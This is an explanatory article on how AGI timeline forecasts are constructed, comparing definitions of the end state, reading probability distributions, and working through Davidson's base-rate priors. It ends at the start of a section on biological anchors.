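# How AGI timeline forecasts are constructed and what end states they presuppose

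## What an AGI timeline forecast contains

An AGI (artificial general intelligence) timeline forecast puts probabilities on the dates by which machines will have some broad human-level ability. Forecasters define that ability differently. Some mean a machine that could do any desk job as well as a strong professional. Others forecast a narrower event, such as AI that can run an AI company's research without people. Governments, companies and people choosing careers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare.

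The published dates are decades apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI that could replace a company's human researchers would arrive during 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 for AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, put the midpoint of his estimate at 2038. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the estimate in early December was April 2030.

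All of these people follow the same models and much the same research. Some of the gap between their forecasts reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a good part of it arises because their dates refer to different events, rest on different assumptions, or mark different points on a probability distribution. Newspapers usually report only a year, but a forecast has four parts: an end state, a probability distribution over dates, the conditions the forecaster assumes, and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened.

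### The end state, the conditions and the rule

The end state is the capability or condition whose arrival the forecaster dates. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts when a commercial system will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system could meet the first definition but not the second because it is poor at tax law or too expensive, so the 2027 date and the 2050 date could, at least on paper, both come true.

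Every forecaster also makes assumptions about how people will behave in the meantime. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind that forecast, was unclear about this for a while. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

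Assuming no slowdown makes the technical question cleaner, but a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for the chance of one. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2032 with no slowdown, and the reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival by then, the reader's own estimate should be 0.75 × 0.50, or about 38%.

The rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived matters once somebody claims that it has. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its model Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it still lacked a creative spark.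 No experiment will settle their disagreement, because the three are applying different tests.

Ord compares approaching AGI to hiking up a mountain into a cloud. From the valley, hikers can see that the mountain goes into the cloud, and it makes sense to pack ropes. Once the mist begins to thicken, they can't identify the step at which they entered. Similarly, the concept of AGI is useful for planning but gets less useful near the boundary, so a forecaster needs to set a rule in advance for what counts as crossing it.

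Metaculus has a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the prediction market Manifold sets out the terms in its copy of the question. A single unified system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach stated scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of programming. The question resolves on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The Forecasting Research Institute instead counts AGI as existing once more than half of its own panelists agree that it does. That rule probably adds some delay, since a system has to exist for a while before most of a panel will agree that it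 is AGI.

Many forecasts have no rule for deciding whether they came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that Benaich gives no definition, although the report grades its own predictions every year. A sympathetic grader and a hostile one could therefore reach opposite verdicts at the end of 2027 without either making a mistake.

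### Reading the distribution

In a hypothetical distribution, a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2050, and a 10% chance of never arriving.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2029–2032 | 30% | 7.5% | 50% |
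| 2033–2050 | 30% | 1.7% | 80% |
| After 2050 | 10% | spread thinly | 90% |
| Never | 10% | none | none |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, here the end of 2032. Half of the probability falls within the six years before that date, while the other half extends from there to beyond 2050 and includes the chance that AGI never arrives. Statisticians call this long stretch of later dates a long right tail.

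A forecaster might put 8% on AGI arriving in 2027, 12% on 2028, and 10%, 8%, 7% and 5% on the next four years. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, yet the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 20%. The forecaster can therefore consistently say that 2028 is the likeliest year and that AGI probably won't arrive by then. The median is 2032, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mode comes four years earlier because the 80% remaining after 2028 is spread over many years, each with less than 12%.

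Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a real forecast with the same shape as the invented one, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord described it in 2026, before Kokotajlo's group shifted to earlier dates that November, the mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median was 2030. There was also a 10% chance that such AI was more than 25 years away. Ord objects that no single number sums up this distribution. An official who is told "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five.

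Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, in April 2025. The year in the title was a mode, or most likely year. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong, while admitting that the group had not displayed its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to the end of 2030, which was a real delay but not the one the newspapers reported.

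Forecasters seldom quote the mean date. The mean has no finite value if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, and even without that chance, a few very late dates can make it much later. Manifold displays a mean date of 2036 for the question on which the Metaculus median is 2030. Some of the six-year gap may come from differences between the two sites' users, but the mean is also later than the median when a forecast has a long right tail.

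The chance of "never" also affects the median. If the invented forecaster were asked only when AGI would arrive, supposing it does, the remaining 90% would become the whole. The median would then fall where the running total reaches 45%, at the end of 2031, which is a year earlier than before. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its question in this form. Its median of 2050 supposes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Including the other 20% would move the median some years past 2050.

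### Short, middle and long timelines

People in the field sort forecasts into "short" and "long" timelines but don't agree on the date that separates them. From here on, *short* means arrival by the end of 2030, *middle* means 2031 to 2040, and *long* means after 2040. One person's forecast will normally put some probability in each bracket. If the probability for 2033 to 2050 is spread evenly, the invented forecaster gives 38% to the short bracket, about 25% to the middle, about 27% to the long and 10% to never. The median falls in the middle bracket, even though that bracket is the least likely of the three.

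The everyday meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed a lot since about 2020. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, traced the change in an essay in the newsletter *Rising Tide* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that very advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years, and people with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

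By 2025 the short end of the range had moved to two or three years. Ord's example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example for the long end is the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In 2020, a forecast of 2045 would have been well inside the range of debate, and closer to the short end than the long one.

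Individual forecasters also shortened their timelines. According to the AI Futures Project's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. Not everyone has made this shift, though. One reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who had recently laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them.

### The technology behind the dates

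Most recent forecasts start from the progress of large language models. A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers have the network predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more probable. Predicting well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check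 the answer, so the reward needs no human judge. Compared with a few years ago, more of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, kept 40% busy for 100 days, perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers also find better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If today's methods need a third of the operations that an older method needed for the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the older standard. The AI Futures Project notes that nobody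 can calculate this multiplier without first choosing a measure of capability. The group also doubts that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do, and its website now shows a capability score by default.

Such scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way so that different models, including one company's models a year apart, can be compared. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and leading models were scoring above 80% on it by late 2025. Forecasters can extend the trend in benchmark scores, but the scores sometimes overstate what models can do. A model may have seen the questions during training, and tidy questions leave out much of what makes real work hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and practical performance the "evaluation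 gap". A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend estimates when models will reach a given score, and still needs to argue that a model with that score could do the job.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act as well as answer. This software, called scaffolding, gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to run programs on. The model makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, and may repeat this for hours with little supervision. For example, a person might give an agent a software bug and get back a tested fix. Agents matter to timelines because most end states involve completing long tasks, in which one early error can spoil all the later work.

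### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters turn this evidence into a distribution in several ways. The oldest method treats AGI as one more ambitious research goal and uses base rates for how often, and how quickly, people have reached comparable goals. Compute-based methods estimate how much training compute the end state would need and when somebody will be able to afford it. Trend extrapolation measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete and extends the curve. Models of AI research, such as the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), simulate what happens when AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Surveys and prediction platforms collect the judgments of AI researchers, practised forecasters and company leaders, who may have used any of these methods or none.

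## Defining the capability to be dated

All of these methods need a defined end state, and the exact definition matters more as the expected date gets closer. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Someone who expects one version of AGI in two years may reasonably expect a stricter version in five. Someone whose median is 2070 can use a vaguer definition, because three years hardly matter in a forecast that uncertain.

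### What a definition has to settle

The narrowest end states in common use cover only software engineering. Broader ones add AI research, or everything a person can do at a computer, and the broadest include physical work such as wiring a house. A system's breadth is separate from its skill. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas can date AGI to those early models because he cares about breadth and sets almost no minimum for skill.

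A forecaster who sets a minimum must choose which people to compare the machine with. AI could match the median programmer years before it matches the best one. The choice matters most in work such as research, where a few people's judgment can be worth more than a lot of ordinary effort.

Cost matters too. Few law firms would use a system that can do a lawyer's work but costs $5,000 an hour to run. A forecaster who sets a cost limit will give a later date than one who doesn't, though perhaps not much later, because the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly.

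Some forecasters date when a machine could do the work, and others date when it does. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told the researchers they surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, as feasible if a leading laboratory that chose to build a system for it could do so within a year, so a milestone can be reached before the machine exists. Adoption comes later, sometimes much later, but statisticians can measure it.

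It also matters whether one system has to do everything. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and the company used its public model Astra to formalize and check it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) uses the case to warn that Astra can't necessarily do by itself what several systems did together. For a forecast about jobs, however, a collection of specialist systems might do just as well as a single general one.

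Another relevant capability is learning on the job. A new employee usually improves over the first few months, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes and whatever text it can take in at once. Epoch AI tries to measure this ability with *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models repeatedly play an obscure card-based board game and take notes, and the researchers check whether the scores improve. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, would set a stricter standard, because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet.

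### AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts dates for a series of narrower milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), informally defined as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To pass the group's formal test, AI coders must be able to replace every human coder at a present-day AI company, keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without any AI, and use no more than 5% of the company's compute.

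A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass the coding test and have "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its taste must match that of a staff in which every human researcher is as good as the company's best, and it can use 1% of the company's compute. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were comparing the SAR with the best researchers in the world, a somewhat higher bar if the company doesn't already employ them.

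Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match or beat the leading human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". In the formal test, the system would get a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, after which it must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

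The group defines superintelligence as exceeding the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. It measures these gaps in standard deviations. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median professional, superintelligence must be eight above the best human, or twelve above the median.

These definitions are unusually precise, but two people can still read them differently. A reader of the group's spring 2026 forecast objected that no company will ever have to choose between losing all its engineers and losing all its AI, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether AC had arrived. One of the forecasters agreed but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader complained about the word "virtually", comparing it to forecasting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the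 speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%.

The forecasters used the same definition of AC but disagreed about how much it requires. Kokotajlo thought that an AI would need to complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled human one year. Lifland's figure was 125 years. Kokotajlo's was lower because he thought that coders' tasks take less time and that the AI could be less reliable. Changing his figure to Lifland's moved the model's date for AC from October 2028 to December 2029.

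Cotra suggests three thresholds that apply to any kind of work. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make at least some progress without humans. Farming hasn't reached this threshold, because tractors have raised yields enormously but still need people. AI reaches *parity* when removing it would slow the work more than removing the humans would, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed the work up, as in chess. AC is essentially parity in coding, so a company with an AC might keep its engineers because people and AI together could still do better than AI alone.

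Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy less than a year later. She doubts anyone will notice when it reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to an AI that could barely keep it going.

### Definitions that cover most or all work

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions leave out work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

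The surveyed researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The two milestones should be closer together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues did not specify which human workers they meant, so a respondent could compare the machine with an average surgeon or a great one.

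The Forecasting Research Institute used a more specific definition. Its AGI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how well people performed in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, so in a job with 20 such tasks it can fail at two. This condition is looser than it looks, because those two tasks might be the reason anyone hires for the job. The word "every" makes the definition much stricter, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI.

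In a footnote, though, the institute describes the same milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and leaves out the cost limit. A panelist using the footnote's definition would be forecasting a different event.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether physical work counts or how to measure "most", and both affect which systems qualify. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. An AI that took over all of them would still fall short of "most" work, whether one counts jobs or wages. But much of the work in hospitals and schools is also non-physical, and including it could push the total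 past half.

Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer as a remote worker would and work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei sets no cost limit but requires that the computers used for training can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

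Forecasters instead define transformative AI by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2020 report, Cotra made this measurable as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Without that condition, slow adoption, such as from a long regulatory delay, would postpone the arrival of transformative AI, however capable the software had become.

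### Scores and tests

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated AGI as a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). "Emerging" AI performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. They graded narrow and general systems separately, and counted a system as general if it could handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. The scale made it easier to say what people disagreed about, but nobody could use it to calculate a grade because Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work.

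*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its measure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities, and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and counts a total of 100% as AGI.

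| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now out of date, but the breakdown still shows which abilities improved quickly and which hardly changed. Neither model could form lasting memories from its experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. Doubling the weight on memory storage would reduce GPT-5's score to 57 out of 110, or about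 52%.

Metaculus avoids weights by requiring a system to pass all of a few tests. To count as "weakly general" AI in its easier question, a single system must pass the kind of conversation test required for the Loebner Silver Prize, part of an old contest for chatbots that imitate people. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

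In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the video game. But the rule requires a single system, so three successes by three models don't strictly meet it. A current model could probably manage all three, and the harder part may be finding someone willing to test a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under the right conditions.

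The forecasts fit that explanation. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was August 2027. In the second half of 2026 it was almost the same, 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Over the same period, the median for the harder question moved from October 2033 to November 2030, and by early December 2026 it was April 2030. If forecasters thought ability was the only obstacle, both dates would probably have moved. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker system, but that date has passed and the question is still open.

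The harder question has four tests. One is a two-hour conversation, and another involves a model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent. The other two have exact thresholds. A system must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

OpenAI's o1 models passed 90% on MMLU, the knowledge test, in 2024. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question also requires at least 75% in every subject, but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that this condition had been removed by March 2026. The best current models could probably pass the programming test as well, although developers now mostly report results on newer benchmarks. Neither the two-hour conversation nor the model car has a well-known public demonstration. The 2030 median is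 therefore partly a forecast about robotics, which isn't part of AC, SAR or TED-AI.

People can disagree about how to run even a fixed test. AGI Society lists two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would be right or wrong depending on the software. The organizers add that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

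### Which definitions imply which

Most of these definitions differ in more than one respect.

| End state | Work covered | Human standard | Limit on cost or computing | Physical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding at an AI company | Its coders, without AI | 5% of the company's compute | No |
| SAR | AI research, including coding | The best researchers, without AI | 1% of compute, plus 5% for coding | No |
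| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Half of US AI compute for any tenth of remote jobs | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th percentile | 5 times human cost | No |
| HLMI | Every task | Unspecified workers | Cheaper than people | Yes, read literally |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Unspecified workers | Cheaper than people | Yes |
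| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None | Unclear |
| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields | A Nobel Prize winner | Enough computing for millions of copies | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | None | No |
| Metaculus's general AI | Four tests | Varies by test | None | Yes |

If one milestone implies another, it can't be more likely than the other to arrive by any given date. SAR implies AC, because a SAR has to pass the coding test for AC. Anyone who gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 must therefore give AC at least 60% by then. Superintelligence implies TED-AI in the same way. HLMI implies FAOL as long as occupations are made up of tasks. On that reading FAOL shouldn't come later than HLMI, but the surveyed researchers' combined dates put it later.

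TED-AI seems to imply SAR, since AI research is a cognitive task, but the formal tests don't guarantee it. AI research could be among the 5% of remote jobs that a TED-AI can't do, and a TED-AI can use far more computing power than a SAR. HLMI would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's conditions on ability and price if "human workers" includes the top tenth of professionals, but it would also have to be on sale to count as the institute's AGI.

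The other pairs have no fixed order. A robot-equipped system could pass all four Metaculus tests but do accounting poorly, and a TED-AI could replace every accountant but still be unable to build the car. Transformative AI might come from a collection of narrow systems that together meet none of the other definitions, or it might come long after HLMI if governments or customers resist using the machines.

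Forecasters often expect capabilities to arrive in a particular order. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They expect automated researchers to build more general systems quickly. This is a prediction about the speed of research, so someone could consistently accept the 2027 date for SAR but reject the early date for TED-AI.

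### One system judged by six definitions

A hypothetical system writes software and proves theorems better than almost anyone. In both fields it can check its own work, by running the code or verifying the proof. It is much weaker where feedback is slow or absent, as in choosing a research program or deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. It has no body and costs ten times as much as a person doing the same work.

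| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Probably, but not by the formal test | It can do the coding but probably needs too much compute |
| SAR | No | Its research taste is too weak |
| TED-AI | No | Too many cognitive tasks depend on judgment |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | It costs too much and fails in many occupations |
| HLMI | No | It fails on judgment, physical work and cost |
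| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Close, if its memory is good | Their score has no category for judgment and no cost limit |

The two versions of AC give different results. Under the informal version, a company might well keep the system and let its engineers go, however much the system cost. The formal test requires the system to do the coders' work using no more than 5% of the company's compute budget. If the company pays its coders $1 billion a year, the system would cost $10 billion a year to do their work, so the company would need a compute budget of $200 billion a year.

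If the price fell by 90%, the required budget would fall to $20 billion and the system might pass. It would also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit, but it would still fail in every occupation that depends on the judgment it lacks. Attaching a robot wouldn't change any of the six verdicts. A forecaster who expects AI to look like this system for the next few years could reasonably conclude that AC is close while the institute's AGI is decades away.

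### Why nobody can score "AGI 2027"

If the best AI at the end of 2027 resembles the imagined system, the prediction "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026* will be nearly right under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and wrong under the Forecasting Research Institute's. Benaich's only stated reason is that AI is progressing very fast, which is relevant to when a system will reach a given threshold but doesn't define the threshold.

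Another of Benaich's predictions had the numerical thresholds that are missing here. According to Lee, the report graded the previous year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and it graded predictions with several conditions on all of them. One of the wrong predictions was that shopping by AI agents would take off. It set thresholds of 5% of large retailers' online sales and $5 billion of advertising aimed at agents. People did start shopping with agents, but their use met neither threshold. Because the prediction had numbers, readers learned that agent shopping existed and was still small.

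Lee also defends leaving AGI undefined, but not very persuasively. The prediction marked the report's tenth year, and Lee suggests Benaich may have meant it more as a declaration than a measurement. Lee adds that leaving the term undefined might be the honest choice, since nobody agrees on a definition and choosing one more or less decides the answer. But a forecaster who can't choose between definitions can give a date for each, as the AI Futures Project does.

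Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have a bet, with the same deadline, that a panel of judges can settle. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000), so the stakes roughly indicate how confident he was.

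## Forecasting from base rates and computing power

Someone who has chosen an end state can make an initial estimate of its probability while knowing almost nothing about AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Every year since, this person has received a message saying how much research effort has gone into AI so far and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

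Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is a demanding end state, roughly TED-AI with a tighter limit on price.

### Counting the failed years

Davidson started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then taking the share of days with a sunrise. For AGI, all the real observations are failures, one for each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure makes one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66.

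Davidson generalized the rule by letting the number of imaginary failures vary. Call that number b and keep the single imaginary success. The chance of AGI in the very first year is then 1/(1+b). After n real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(1+b+n), and the chance of yet another failure is (b+n)/(b+n+1). Multiplying these gives the chance of m more failures in a row:

(b+n)/(b+n+1) × (b+n+1)/(b+n+2) × … × (b+n+m−1)/(b+n+m) = (b+n)/(b+n+m)

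Everything in the middle cancels, because each denominator is the next numerator. The chance of success within m years is what remains, m/(b+n+m).

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years. For the ten years after that, the formula gives:

| Imaginary failures (b) | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 10 years | Further wait until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 10/81, about 12% | 71 years |
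| 99 | 1 in 100 | 10/179, about 5.6% | 169 years |
| 299 | 1 in 300 | 10/379, about 2.6% | 369 years |

The values in the last column come from setting m equal to b+n. They grow by one year with every year that passes without AGI, which is strange for a forecast. The method is better suited to estimating the probability of AGI in the next decade or two than a median date.

The top row is Laplace's original rule, which Davidson rejects for AGI. It implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a period counts as one attempt. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each month is an attempt and falls to 83% if each two-year period is.

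Davidson therefore based the first-year chance instead on how long comparable projects took. One comparison was with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken alone, that would suggest a first-year chance of about 1 in 76, but the list presumably omits technologies that nobody completed. After considering four such comparisons, Davidson favored a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. He called all the arguments for these numbers "fairly weak".

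If the central estimate is right, seventy years of failure are weak evidence against AGI, because they reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought, before anybody had tried, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### What counts as an attempt

If each calendar year is one attempt, a year with a handful of AI researchers counts as much as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore also tried two other definitions of an attempt: a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, and a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest AI systems. If the percentage is 1%, a doubling counts as about 70 attempts, however long it takes. Because both quantities have been growing quickly, a recent decade contains far more attempts than an early one. Davidson's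 central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting compute.

To combine them, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, acknowledging that he set these weights by intuition. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favorable inputs gave 1% and 5%, while more favorable ones gave 18% and 35%. The favorable case mostly counted from 2000, on the theory that serious attempts could begin only once computing power comparable to the brain's was affordable.

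None of these versions account for how close AI has come to AGI. They count 2026 as one more failed year, the same as any year in the 1970s, despite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately. The result is a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster then adjusts with other evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term chances of AGI too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near it. Today the omission probably makes those chances too low.

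Davidson also assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unrealistic for a project with several stages. He checked this with models in which researchers must complete a series of steps. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates came within a factor of two of the simple model's. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

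The method can hardly distinguish between end states, which is the bigger problem for anyone comparing them. "Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build" describes TED-AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI and several easier milestones equally well. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses, noting that the judgments behind the inputs might not change at all if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet.

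### Biological anchors

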